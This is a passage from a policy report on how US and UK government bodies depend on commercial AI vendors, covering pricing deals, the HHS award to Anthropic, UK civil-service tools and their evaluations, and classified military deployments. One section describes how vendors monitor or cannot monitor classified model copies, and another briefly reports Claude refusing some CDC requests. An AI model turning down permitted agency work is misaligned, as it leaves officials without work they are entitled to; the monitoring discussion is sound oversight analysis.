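A GSA official later explained that agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. That is reasonable, but it means agencies start from a product rather than a need. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, noticed this in federal AI buying more generally. Although agencies sometimes looked for AI to meet a requirement, in other cases companies brought them AI when they had no specific requirement for it.

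The first offers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were due to run out at the end of September 2026. That month, GSA announced a new agreement with OpenAI, which runs for 27 months from 1 October and gives agencies 50% off the price of what they use, with no platform fee or minimum order. Anthropic extended its old offer by a month and then, on 27 October, agreed to a 40% discount on the same pay-for-use basis, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Google has extended its offer twice at the old price, most recently to 28 February 2027, as Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

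| Vendor | First offer | Terms in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage prices, to the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 40% off usage prices |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | First offer extended to 28 February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | First offer still running, to March 2027 |

(When Anthropic extended its first offer, Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, gave the price as $1 per user, not per agency. Either is close to free.)

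Vendors measure use in tokens, the short fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so an agency's bill now grows with every document its staff upload. FedScoop described agencies as dependent on promotional prices and doubted that the new billing method would solve their cost problem. The analyst firm Gartner says usage bills are hard to predict because vendors disclose little about how they count tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill.

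Usage pricing also makes agencies pay for second opinions. Under the flat fee, an official who had read Claude's summary of the two clinic evaluations could ask ChatGPT and Gemini for theirs at no extra cost. Under usage pricing, those two extra summaries would probably add little to the bill, but a manager trying to trim it could easily see them as waste.

Under the new terms, agencies can stop using the models at any time, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires a minimum purchase. Whether an agency can stop in practice depends on how much of its staff's work relies on the model.

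### Access and use

GSA says the OneGov AI deals have expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The federal civilian workforce is smaller than that, even including postal workers, so the figure probably includes military personnel.

The announced figure also counts people who can use the tools, and the announcement gives no figure for how many do. The two numbers can be far apart. Staff used GSA's earlier in-house chatbot only lightly, for instance, whereas State Department employees use theirs to help draft diplomatic cables. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* finds that the scale and pace of AI use vary significantly between agencies, so a government-wide average wouldn't describe any of them very well.

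Average usage is a weak guide to how much a model influences an agency. If only one official in twenty uses a model regularly, but those officials write the options papers, the model could affect most of the agency's important decisions.

GSA also says the AI deals have saved $1.4 billion, which works out at $400 for each of the 3.5 million. This is a saving only if agencies would otherwise have bought the same tools at a higher price, and many would presumably not have bought them for everyone. The figure may be more useful as a rough estimate of what the vendors gave up to get their products to officials. The vendors presumably hope to earn some of it back.

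### One platform, several vendors

USAi ought to make agencies less dependent on any one of these companies, because an agency that joins can change models without negotiating a new contract. GSA launched the platform in August 2025 at no charge. By 2 September 2026, GSA had updated its website to say that USAi costs a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026).

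Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, made the case for paying in October. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), he argues that GSA saves each agency months of work by handling the purchasing, security approval and testing once for everybody. Before, he said, agencies kept running separate pilots and solving the same problems over and over. Palmer also said that GSA was moving from small pilots towards broader operational use. (A Maryland company with the confusingly similar name (US)AI has its own OneGov contract, which has nothing to do with the platform. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reported the deal in October.)

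Testing once for all agencies brings a real saving, but the agencies then share any problems that GSA's testers miss. The new platform fee could also lead some agencies to go directly to a vendor. An agency that mostly uses ChatGPT can now get it from OpenAI without the fee, but it would then lose the easy comparison with other vendors' models.

GSA's USAi platform had its first serious test on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. Agencies using or piloting Claude included the health department and the Office of Personnel Management, the government's HR agency, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported that GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and from the Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue from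 which agencies order at pre-negotiated prices. A court suspended the order in late March, and on 3 April GSA announced that it was restoring Anthropic's technology, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law-firm briefing.

Officials who lost Claude could still choose models from other companies on the platform, so having several vendors protects an agency from losing its AI altogether. But one decision at GSA changed which models were available to every agency on the platform, and a decision like that can move many agencies to a different source of advice in the same week. An official who moved from Claude to another model in March had no easy way of knowing how the new model's answers tended to differ.

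### The health department and Claude

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) argued that it couldn't do without one of its AI vendors, even though it had two. It gave its staff ChatGPT in autumn 2025 and added Claude in December, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the part of HHS that regulates medicines, was also running its own chatbot, Elsa, on Claude.

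HHS cut off staff access to Claude on 2 March 2026, the first working day after Trump's order. In NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*, one FDA employee said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". But an internal email told staff to move their work to other AI tools the department had approved, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool*. The FDA began moving its AI tool, Elsa, to Google's Gemini.

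Claude had evidently returned to HHS by October, when the department was trying to keep it. In June, HHS had also planned a pilot for employees who needed more than a chatbot, to learn what it would take to offer more sophisticated AI across the agency (Kelley, 2026, *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots*). Work that relies on such tools is usually harder to move to another vendor than a chatbot is.

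On 19 October, 12 days before Anthropic's $1 offer was due to end, HHS gave notice that it intended to award Anthropic a contract without competition. It described the contract as a limited award to keep the service going until a competitive purchase was ready. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) quotes the department's reasoning that "the requirement is continuity of the existing Claude deployment". HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarising, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls.

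That reasoning is circular. If the requirement is to keep using Claude, only Anthropic can meet it, and any incumbent supplier could win a contract on the same grounds. The list of needs doesn't support the argument either, because most of it describes what every vendor's chatbot does. In March, HHS had also told the same staff to do their work with a tool other than Claude.

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement lawyer who had already warned about agencies becoming dependent on AI vendors, told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence on Claude. If switching had become too painful or too expensive, she said, the department had negotiated badly despite plenty of warning. She also questioned the claim that only one company could supply such general services. She thought the department wanted to avoid switching because it would be "a pain", which she said is not a normal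 justification for skipping competition.

Neither HHS nor Anthropic answered FedScoop's questions. In the department's defense, it had already put its staff through one abrupt switch that year, the award was meant to be temporary, and it said it would eventually buy from several vendors through an open competition, though FedScoop couldn't tell whether that competition had started. Eight days after the notice, GSA announced the 40% discount on Claude, which should offset some of the price rise. The discount doesn't resolve Tillipman's objection, and FedScoop later reported that questions about the award continued.

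The prices available that week give some idea of how strong the lock-in was. Agencies could still get Gemini for $0.47, Grok for $0.42, and ChatGPT at half price, but HHS chose to arrange a new award for Claude. Its staff may have found Claude much better, or the others may have lacked some control the department needed, but HHS justified the award on the grounds of continuity.

Even so, HHS can leave Claude. It managed without it in March, and the FDA's move towards Gemini suggests that it can rebuild even a custom tool on another company's model. But HHS would rather not go through the disruption of leaving again, and that reluctance may be enough to harm the quality of advice. Suppose an HHS analyst found that Claude's summaries consistently played down the weaker results in clinic evaluations. A department that has just told the public that no other product will do has a reason to explain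 the finding away, while one with no attachment to the model could drop it within days.

### What agencies spend

Spending, the usual measure of market concentration, is misleading here. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* covers 1,743 federal contracts with "AI" in their descriptions. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of their potential value, and Brookings calls other agencies' spending "almost an afterthought". IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, which uses the same data, puts the department's share at 1,319 contracts worth up to $90.7 billion. That leaves 424 contracts, worth at most about $1 billion, for all other agencies combined.

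Two industry categories receive 98% of the money, and IBM calls the market concentrated for that reason. The categories are so broad that thousands of unrelated suppliers could share that 98%. One includes engineers, lawyers and consultants, and the other includes publishers, telephone companies and software firms. Brookings notes a relatively large number of vendors with only one or two contracts each, and takes this as a sign that the government is still experimenting.

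The OneGov offers barely show up in these figures, which can make civilian agencies seem to use little AI and to buy it from many companies. If 100 agencies had each accepted all four first-round offers, the total would have been $289, and even that would be missing if the contract descriptions didn't mention AI. Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026) reports that one State Department bureau placed an $18,960 order with Anthropic in February 2026. In a table of spending, that order would look nearly 19,000 times as important as a $1 deal giving Claude to an entire department.

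Another problem with potential value is that it measures what a contract could eventually be worth rather than what an agency has spent. Measuring reliance directly would require knowing how many officials in each agency use each vendor's model, and for which tasks. Some of this information exists, because USAi already gives managers usage trends for their own staff.

Spending records should become more informative now that OpenAI and Anthropic charge for use, because an agency that relies heavily on their models will have a bigger bill. The records will still have gaps, because agencies can buy ChatGPT through resellers and cloud marketplaces instead of directly from OpenAI, and the record of such a purchase may name only the reseller.

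## How dependent the UK civil service is

The British government began by building its own AI tools for officials. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a unit of DSIT, made a package of them named Humphrey. A freedom of information request showed that four of the tools ran on models from the US companies OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance* (2025). i.AI has since retired Redbox, the most general tool, because departments now have chatbots from Microsoft and Google.

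| Tool | Job | Model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redbox | General chatbot for summaries, drafts and briefings | Choice of GPT, Claude or Gemini | Retired in 2025 |
| Consult | Sorts replies to public consultations into themes | GPT-4o (July 2025) | Spreading after tests on 26 live consultations |
| Parlex | Searches and summarises debates and parliamentary questions | GPT-4o (December 2025) | In use, with over 700 active users |
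| Lex | Searches legislation | GPT (June 2025), now whichever model the user connects | In use |
| Minute | Transcribes and summarises meetings | – | On trial in 2025 |
| GCS Assist | Drafts and reviews government communications | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (October 2025) | In use |

The Cabinet Office built GCS Assist separately, for the government's communications staff. Most of the other details come from i.AI's *Building better government*, a page that lists the unit's projects.

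### What the tools do to advice

Ministers' private offices use Parlex to prepare briefings and get ready for debates, and the teams that take bills through Parliament use it to gauge members' views on those bills. When DSIT published its record of the tool in December 2025, Parlex's copy of Hansard, the official report of debates, went back only to 2020. Parlex would have given a minister preparing for a debate on rural clinics nothing that MPs said about them before 2020, and every other private office using it would have had the same gap. i.AI warns users that the summaries are a starting point and can miss tone and political context.

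Consult analyses what the public tells the government. It proposes themes for each question and then assigns every reply to one or more of them. In the clinics case, it would turn the forty letters into counts of how many people raised travel times, waiting lists and other themes.

Most civil service meetings have no minute-taker, according to Global Government Forum's *Yes, civil servant*, so Minute's AI summary may be the only account that anyone reads. If a regional manager mentions that a clinic closed in March and the summary omits it, a colleague who missed the meeting would have to read the transcript to find out.

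GCS Assist has more influence on what the government tells the public than on what it decides. About 6,500 communicators had access in October 2025. The Cabinet Office gives them more than 50 ready-made prompts, a system prompt written for government communications, and an optional library of official documents that includes the Plan for Change, the government's statement of its priorities. Some uniformity is intended, because a government wants its departments to explain a policy in the same way.

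Officials also use AI to criticise drafts, which is closer to an independent adviser's job. The Department for Business and Trade developed its version of Redbox into DBT Assist, which includes a "Submissions Checker" for the papers that officials send to ministers. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) quotes a policy adviser who described the checker as "an independent pair of eyes". The check is only partly independent if the adviser wrote the submission with help from the same model. The adviser also liked that fewer papers came back for correction. This saves time, but papers sometimes come back because a senior colleague has read them and disagreed.

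A minister told Parliament in May 2026 that officials who draft legislation most commonly use AI to check, critique and interrogate their drafts (Parallel Parliament, *Cabinet Office*, 2026).

### From Redbox to Copilot and Gemini

Redbox reached more than 6,000 users, who sent it 1.3 million messages. In February 2025 alone they gave it 7,000 documents, including policies and grant evaluations much like the two in the clinics case. i.AI had built it because departments had no approved chatbot for sensitive material. Within months Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were widely available in government, and i.AI decided that its engineers could do more good elsewhere.

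That was a sensible use of engineers, but it meant losing a useful feature of Redbox, which let an official switch between three companies' models in one window, with what DSIT called "the thinnest possible wrapper" around them. An official whose department supplies only Gemini has to leave the approved tool to get a second company's answer.

Some of i.AI's newer work makes the chatbots that the government buys more useful. It has released software that lets companies' models search Hansard, and Lex now connects to products such as Copilot. The government still builds the search tools, but the answer comes from whichever product the official has connected.

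Departments also give ministers and their special advisers, who are political appointees, access to approved AI tools, according to a June 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport* (2026). A minister who doubts a briefing can therefore check it with the same chatbot that officials used to help write it.

On 5 November 2026, Computer Weekly published the clearest figure for this dependence. In reply to a freedom of information request, officials disclosed that ten of eleven Cabinet Office tools run on US companies' models. They withheld the continuity plans, which should set out how work would continue if a supplier failed. The requester sells a rival product and so has an interest in making the dependence look alarming, but the count comes from the officials.

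The count covers only one department and gives a tool with twenty users the same weight as one with thousands. It is also better evidence about a loss of access than about shared mistakes, because the ten tools may use models from several companies that err in different ways. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) reports that the US government suspended access to two Anthropic models in June. After that, outsiders would reasonably want to know whether the continuity plans name a replacement, though there may be good security reasons for keeping the plans secret.

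### Three memoranda

DSIT has also signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three companies. Such memoranda set out an intention to cooperate and are usually not legally binding.

The earliest is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), from February. It mainly covers helping citizens find government information and services online, and continuing joint research with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in July, focuses more on the civil service itself. The two sides agree to look for ways to deploy models "throughout government" and help civil servants work more efficiently, and name justice, defence and education as possible areas. Both are voluntary and leave future procurement decisions open.

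Google's agreement is the most detailed. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), Google will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and may lend engineers to departments and to i.AI. It will also give the AI Security Institute priority access to its frontier models. The memorandum runs for 36 months and creates no financial commitments. It states that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in any competition for contracts.

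That may be hard to guarantee, because a company whose engineers have already worked inside a department will understand its needs better than a rival will. Anthropic announced that DSIT had chosen it to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and said the project builds on the memorandum.

Under two of the memoranda, the companies also give the government evidence about AI. Anthropic's memorandum provides for the government to use the company's Economic Index, which is based on how people use Claude, to understand AI's place in the economy. Google is to share information about the pace of AI progress and its economic effects. Few others have data like this, so it would be odd for the government to refuse it. But an official advising on whether AI is destroying jobs would depend partly on figures from companies with a stake in the answer, and would need colleagues able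 to question those figures.

In March 2026 an MP or peer asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with the three companies. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, didn't say yes or no, but pointed to the published texts and gave examples, including the GOV.UK assistant and OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He also said that the AI Security Institute had helped to find dozens of vulnerabilities, which OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before releasing their models. That is a benefit, and it comes from government staff doing their own analysis. Without agreed targets, though, Parliament has little to measure the rest of the cooperation against.

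### Whether the government could switch

Ed Newton-Rex, who obtained the 2025 disclosure about Humphrey's models, told The Guardian that the government can't regulate these companies effectively while "baking them into its inner workings as rapidly as possible". He campaigns against training AI on copyrighted work without permission, and ministers were legislating on data and AI at the time. He also wanted the government to keep an open record of Humphrey's mistakes. Such a record would be one of the few ways to notice the same error in several departments.

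Others worry more about lock-in. *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI* (Koopman, 2026) reports a warning about reliance on a handful of foreign companies. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which called the government "worryingly comfortable" with its suppliers, named Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) also says that poor data on digital spending stops the government from making informed decisions, and that inflated claims about savings encourage civil servants to think over-optimism will be rewarded rather than honesty. An official who thinks this has less reason to speak up when an AI tool seems to give bad advice.

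The government responds that it can change models whenever it likes. The Guardian reported that in June 2025 the government had no overarching deals with the AI companies and paid for their models through its existing cloud contracts. A DSIT spokesperson said that buying the technology doesn't prevent the government from regulating it, just as the NHS both buys medicines and regulates them.

The first part of this argument is fairly convincing for the tools the government built itself. The Cabinet Office compared two OpenAI models with one from Anthropic before choosing Claude for GCS Assist, and it has upgraded the model since. But the ability to switch may not be used. DSIT's December 2025 record for Parlex still listed an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. And because the payments go through cloud contracts, swapping models can leave the government just as dependent on Microsoft and Amazon,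 two of the companies the MPs were worried about. The argument also applies less well to Copilot and Gemini, where the vendor also supplies the interface and surrounding software.

If the government finds it hard to stop using Consult, the reason is more likely to be staffing than price. Officials said the Scottish government's use of AI on one consultation cost less than £50, so even a tenfold rise would be trivial. i.AI estimates that central government spends about 75,000 working days a year analysing consultation replies by hand, equivalent to roughly 340 people working full-time. If departments move the staff who do this work to other jobs or let them go, they will find it hard to manage without the tool, however cheap and flexible the contract is.

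The comparison with medicines is also imperfect, because drug trials are supposed to measure whether patients get better, while the government's published tests of these tools mostly measure speed, user satisfaction and agreement with human reviewers.

### What the official evaluations measured

i.AI has tested Consult more thoroughly than its other tools for policy work. Its *Insights* page lists four evaluations on real consultations:

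| Consultation | Replies | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish government, cosmetic procedures | Over 2,000 | Little effect on the ranking of themes |
| Independent Water Commission | Over 50,000 | Reviewers made no changes to Consult's suggested themes for 64–69% of replies |
| Work and Pensions, disability benefits and employment | Over 85,000 | 125 reviewers made no changes for 73% of replies; no evidence of bias |
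| DSIT, digital inclusion | 800 | Faster identification of themes, but staff still had to read every reply to write the report |

In the Scottish evaluation, French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, gave Consult an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1. This score combines precision (P), the share of Consult's labels that the reviewers agreed with, and recall (R), the share of the reviewers' labels that Consult had found:

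F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If the two shares were equal, both would be 76%. About one in four of Consult's labels would then be wrong, and it would have missed about one in four of the correct ones. Its ranking of themes was still nearly identical to the experts', which is possible because when a label is missed on one reply and wrongly added to another, the two errors cancel out in the totals.

Consult's ranking is good enough for a minister who wants to know which concerns are most common. It is less useful for finding something that only one person knows. If one letter in forty mentions that a clinic has closed, the mention will barely affect the ranking, even if Consult labels it perfectly. The DSIT team avoided this problem by reading all 800 replies, which nobody is likely to do with 85,000.

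The agreement figures probably also overstate how well the tool performs, because reviewers were correcting Consult's suggestions and it is easier to leave a suggestion alone than to change it. They also worked quickly. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports a median check time of 23 seconds in Scotland, and reviewers in the benefits evaluation took 19 seconds per reply, enough to read about 80 words. i.AI's estimate for manual analysis works out at about a minute and a half per reply, though that presumably includes devising the themes.

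A stronger design is to have people analyse the replies without seeing the machine's answer. The Department for Transport did this for a rival tool it developed with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. The department also ran a live pilot in which reviewers could see and amend the tool's work. Using both designs on the same replies would show how much seeing the machine's answer affects people's judgements.

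The evidence for the other tools is weaker. DSIT was still evaluating Parlex when it published the December 2025 record. The Cabinet Office reports that GCS Assist saves users about three hours a week and that 98% find it useful, but it relied on user research, including surveys with 334 respondents in the first trial and 278 in the second. People who like a tool are more likely to answer a survey about it, and they may not know when it has misled them.

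i.AI does publish unflattering results. Its evaluation of Extract, which turns old planning documents into digital records, found that the tool could halve the time the work takes but wasn't fit to run without a person correcting it. None of the evaluations it lists, however, tests whether ministers get better advice. To find out, researchers could give two groups of officials the same evidence with one damaging result buried in it, and let only one group use the AI. Reviewers who didn't know which group had written which submission would then count how many mentioned the result.

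## Defence, classified networks and intelligence analysts

Officials can't put secrets into an ordinary chatbot, so armed forces and intelligence agencies need copies of AI models on networks cut off from the public internet. Most of what is publicly known about these copies concerns the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

### What it takes to run a model on a classified network

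The department grades cloud systems by "Impact Level" (IL). IL5 is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data, IL6 is for classified data, and IL7 is for top secret and other highly sensitive material, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

To offer a model at the upper two levels, a cloud firm must first run its own copy of the vendor's trained model in a data centre with no internet connection. Microsoft did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in May 2024. ClearanceJobs reported that up to 10,000 people in the US intelligence agencies could in theory use the tool, but it still had to pass testing and accreditation, in which security officials approve a system for secret work. That took about eight months. Microsoft (2025) announced approval for top secret work in January 2025, and Microsoft (2025) later said the Pentagon had approved the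 same service for IL6 in early February.

The vendor also needs clearance. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support top secret projects, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

Updates take longer too, because each new version needs approval. Anthropic told the court that it can't install a new version of Claude on a classified system by itself. The cloud host and the department's reviewers inspect it first, and the old version keeps running until the customer is satisfied.

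The delay between commercial release and classified use has shrunk. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, almost two years before the government approved Microsoft's service for top secret work. Commercial customers could deploy a later model, GPT-5.2, by mid-December 2025, according to futurework.blog's *GPT-5.2 in Microsoft 365 Copilot and in Microsoft Foundry* (2025). Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) reports that the model was available on both of the company's classified clouds on 15 January 2026, and attributes the faster release to customer demand. A month's delay hardly makes a model out of date, but it gives reviewers little time to look for a slant in its analysis, if they look for one at all.

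### Who can watch or alter the model

On a classified network, a vendor may be unable to watch for misuse, block a request, or replace the model overnight, as it normally can on its commercial service. Anthropic supplies the Pentagon with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic can't enforce its usage policy technically or see directly what the Pentagon does with the model, so the policy is only a promise in a contract. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company also told an appeals court in April 2026 that it has no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon can test its models before deploying them.

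OpenAI negotiated a different arrangement, announced on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Under it, the company runs its own safety software around the model and can update the classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers and researchers with security clearance stay involved. The company argues that this lets it check for itself that the department respects its limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions.

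How much a vendor can see therefore depends on the contract as well as the network. But neither company says it monitors for bad analysis. A summary that omits an inconvenient report isn't a forbidden use, so it shouldn't trigger the classifiers.

If the vendor can't touch the classified copy of a model, testers can examine the exact version that analysts will use, and nobody at the company can bias it afterwards. But if researchers discover a fault in the public model, the classified copy keeps that fault until a corrected version passes review. Tests of the public model may also be a poor guide to how the government one behaves. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The court attributed this to the agency's use of the commercial model instead of Claude Gov.

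Outsiders can see very little of how this works in practice. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information" about contractual guardrails and hadn't told Congress or the public how it uses the tools. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a list of what analysts ask would reveal what they are worried about. But the outside academics and journalists who might notice a recurring error in civilian advice won't see classified advice.

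### Who supplies the Pentagon

By public accounts, Claude was the first large language model used on classified systems. From late 2024 it ran on a Palantir platform cleared for data up to the secret level, according to Live Science's *Anthropic collides with the Pentagon over AI safety*. Microsoft's isolated version of GPT-4 was older but still awaiting accreditation. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded separate contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and in December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work.

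| Network | Supplier | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil (IL5) | Google | Gemini available since December 2025 |
| GenAI.mil (IL5) | OpenAI, xAI | ChatGPT and Grok added on 31 August 2026 |
| Classified (IL6 and IL7) | Microsoft, hosting OpenAI's models | Approved in early 2025 |
| Classified | Anthropic, through Palantir | In use since late 2024; Pentagon moving away from it in August 2026 |
| Classified | SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | Agreements announced on 1 May 2026 |

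GenAI.mil grew quickly. The department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2026). By early February, more than a million people had used the platform, and five of the six military services had made it their main AI platform (DefenseScoop, *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*). The count reached 1.3 million in May, 1.5 million in June and, according to Fortune (2026), 1.7 million at the end of August, in a workforce of 3 million. On 24 September, Graham (2026) reported that the platform had had more than 2 million users in one week.

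These numbers don't all measure the same thing. The 1.3 million in the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* are people who had ever used the platform. They had sent "tens of millions of prompts" in five months, or roughly 15 to 75 each. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes June's 1.5 million as daily users, which is hard to believe given that earlier total, because even one prompt a day from each would come to about 45 million a month. September's figure is more informative because it covers a single week, and it suggests that most of the workforce now uses the platform at least occasionally.

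Until 31 August, all of these people were using Gemini. For nearly nine months, one vendor's model was the only one on the main AI platform of the largest US government department, so any recurring flaw in its output could reach more than a million people at once. Much of the work was probably clerical, but The Next Web's examples include reports to Congress as well as job descriptions, and Congress relies on such reports to oversee the department.

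Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons stopped the plan. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. MeriTalk reported in August that the department was continuing to move away from the company.

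Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, concluded that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and presented the May agreements as a way to get several. DefenseScoop couldn't establish which of the eight companies already had permission to run on classified networks. The eight companies also provide fewer than eight separate sources of advice. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and Oracle is mainly a host too. An agency that gets GPT from Microsoft has the same source of advice as one that gets it from OpenAI.

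The deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications, said in August 2026 that the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA has a leading role in the government's voluntary testing of new models, so the deputy director may have meant inspecting them as much as using them. The February agreement with OpenAI doesn't cover the NSA, which would need its own. The NSA reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model despite the designation, and later lost access to an Anthropic tool.

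### What analysts do with the models

An intelligence analyst reads secret and public reports and writes assessments for people who make decisions. Suppose an analyst covers a country whose army has begun an exercise near a neighbour's border, and 3,000 reports arrive overnight. A model could help at four stages:

1. **Triage.** It ranks the reports, and she reads the top 60.
2. **Translation.** An intercepted officer says something that could mean either "we attack on Thursday" or "we leave on Thursday". The model picks one.
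3. **Summary.** It condenses the 60 reports into a page.
4. **Drafting.** It turns her notes into an assessment of whether the exercise is cover for an invasion.

The analyst will probably scrutinise the draft most carefully, because it carries her name, but the triage of incoming reports may matter more. If the model ranks the crucial report 400th, she never sees it, and nothing in the finished assessment suggests that anything is missing.

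Published descriptions of real use are much vaguer. The Pentagon expects the classified models to help with "data synthesis" and with decisions in complex operations. Microsoft advertises GPT-5.2 to national security customers for explaining trade-offs and producing "defensible plans". Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave DefenseScoop more ordinary examples, such as preparing background reading and formatting talking points.

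Kahn worried about reliance on the models' output as well as on the companies that supply them. She thought the agreements would have little effect at scale unless the Pentagon trained people to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. She added that access to several models helps, because users who compare answers learn that the systems differ. The Stack reported that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sounded cautious when Microsoft launched its isolated model in 2024. One of the agency's officials had earlier called for more research within the national security community.

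OpenAI's contract says its system won't take over high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval. This clause does little to protect analysis, because an assessment isn't formally a decision.

US agencies have published little evidence on whether the models improve analysis. Researchers could test this with the same kind of two-group trial as for ministers' submissions, using an old case whose outcome is known but which the analysts don't recognise. They would need to count both how often each analyst was wrong and how often analysts from different agencies were wrong together.

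### Which of the profession's safeguards survive

Intelligence agencies worried about groupthink long before language models. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets common standards for analysis and Directive 206 sets rules for citing sources. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider other explanations. Agencies also review one another's drafts, and an agency that disagrees with a joint estimate can record a dissent, traditionally in a footnote.

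The sourcing rules hold up best. A reader can follow a footnote back to the original report whether a person or a model wrote the sentence, and anyone who looks up an invented source will find that it doesn't exist. But footnotes don't list the 2,940 reports that the analyst never opened. If five agencies use the same model for triage, all five could overlook the same report and still have perfect footnotes. Directive 203 also covers the quality of an analyst's methods, so agencies could reasonably read it as requiring her to disclose the model's role.

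Alternative analysis is weaker than it looks when a model supplies the alternatives. A model can list three other explanations for the exercise in seconds, while a tired analyst may think of only one. But if every agency gets the same three, they all miss any explanation the model left out, and each can still show that it considered alternatives. Agencies could avoid most of this problem by asking analysts to write down their own explanations before consulting the model.

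Coordination depends on reviewers who have done some analysis of their own. A reviewer at a second agency who has followed the same army for ten years may know that it holds this exercise every autumn. A reviewer who pastes the draft into the same model and asks for weaknesses adds little, though the two reviews look the same in the file.

Agencies that share a model can still dissent, as the State Department's intelligence bureau did over parts of the 2002 estimate on Iraq. But a dissent starts with an analyst who disagrees, and fewer analysts will disagree if they increasingly start from the same draft. Senior officials could easily mistake a fall in dissents for better teamwork. Agencies could cheaply count dissents before and after adopting a model, without access to anyone's prompts. A fall wouldn't prove that the model was responsible, but it would be a good reason to investigate.

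Secrecy preserves some independence. One agency may have an informant in an army's headquarters while another intercepts its radio traffic, with neither allowed to see the other's material. Even if they use the same model, they give it different evidence, so a misleading report from the informant won't affect the agency listening to the radio. But both are exposed to the model's tendencies in interpreting evidence, such as treating large exercises as bluff.

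### When two agencies agree

Readers of intelligence pay attention to how many agencies hold a view, and the agencies encourage this. In the public summary of the 2021 US assessment of COVID-19's origins, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural exposure with low confidence, and one agency leaned towards a laboratory accident with moderate confidence.

Suppose a minister initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the border exercise is cover for an invasion. Two agencies look into it. Each would warn of an invasion 80% of the time if one were coming, and 20% of the time if not. (These numbers are invented.)

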